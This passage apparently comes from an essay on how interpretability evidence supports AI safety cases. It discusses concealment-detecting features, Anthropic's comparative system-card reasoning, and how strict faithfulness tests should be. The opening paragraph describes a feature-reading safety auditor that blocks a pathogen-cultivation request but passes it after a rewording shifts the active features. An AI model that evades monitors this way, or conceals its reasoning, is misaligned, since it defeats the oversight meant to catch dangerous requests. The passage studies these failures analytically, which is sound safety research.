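These findings show that something worrying is present, which takes less evidence than showing that it is absent. A feature that detects concealment half the time can still give testers a good reason to investigate. If the feature stays inactive, though, they can't conclude that the model is concealing nothing. Ladner and Althoff illustrate the risk with a safety auditor who reads a model's most active features. The auditor blocks a request about cultivating a pathogen, but lets it through after a small change in wording makes the features suggest workplace culture.

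*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its 2024 sketches of such arguments, Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case would ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) or a list of active features doesn't provide such a limit.

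At least part of Anthropic's published reasoning relies on comparing models instead. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This argument depends on the judgment about Fable 5 being correct. Two months later, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 referred to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If that uncertainty extends to Fable 5, it also weakens the case for Opus 5.

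### Whether the strictest test is the right one

Geiger and colleagues think they can hold claims about a network's structure to "the highest standard of rigorous falsification" because researchers can measure and change every unit exactly. Another reason to be strict, from Sutter and colleagues, is that matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful. One could therefore require an explanation to pass interchange interventions, causal scrubbing and the test of local consistency.

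Erik Jenner, who compared these tests with colleagues, considers this option but doubts that the strictest criterion is right. If a network computes the same value twice and averages the two copies, the first two tests reject an explanation that mentions only one copy, while the local test usually accepts it. Jenner is unsure whether the explanation must mention the second copy, at least if we care only about ordinary inputs.

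Whether he is right depends on the safety claim. Suppose both copies compute a dose of 40 units. An explanation that mentions only one copy still gives the correct dose for every patient, so the omission does not weaken the first claim. But someone who uses the explanation to halve the dose will edit only that copy, and the network will recommend (20 + 40)/2 = 30 units instead of 20.

Proofs raise a similar question. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might relax worst-case guarantees to typical-case ones, which would stop small errors from adding up to a useless bound. The weaker guarantee could be enough for the first claim, because a hospital may accept a low failure rate among its usual patients. It would not help with the third claim, which is about atypical patients.
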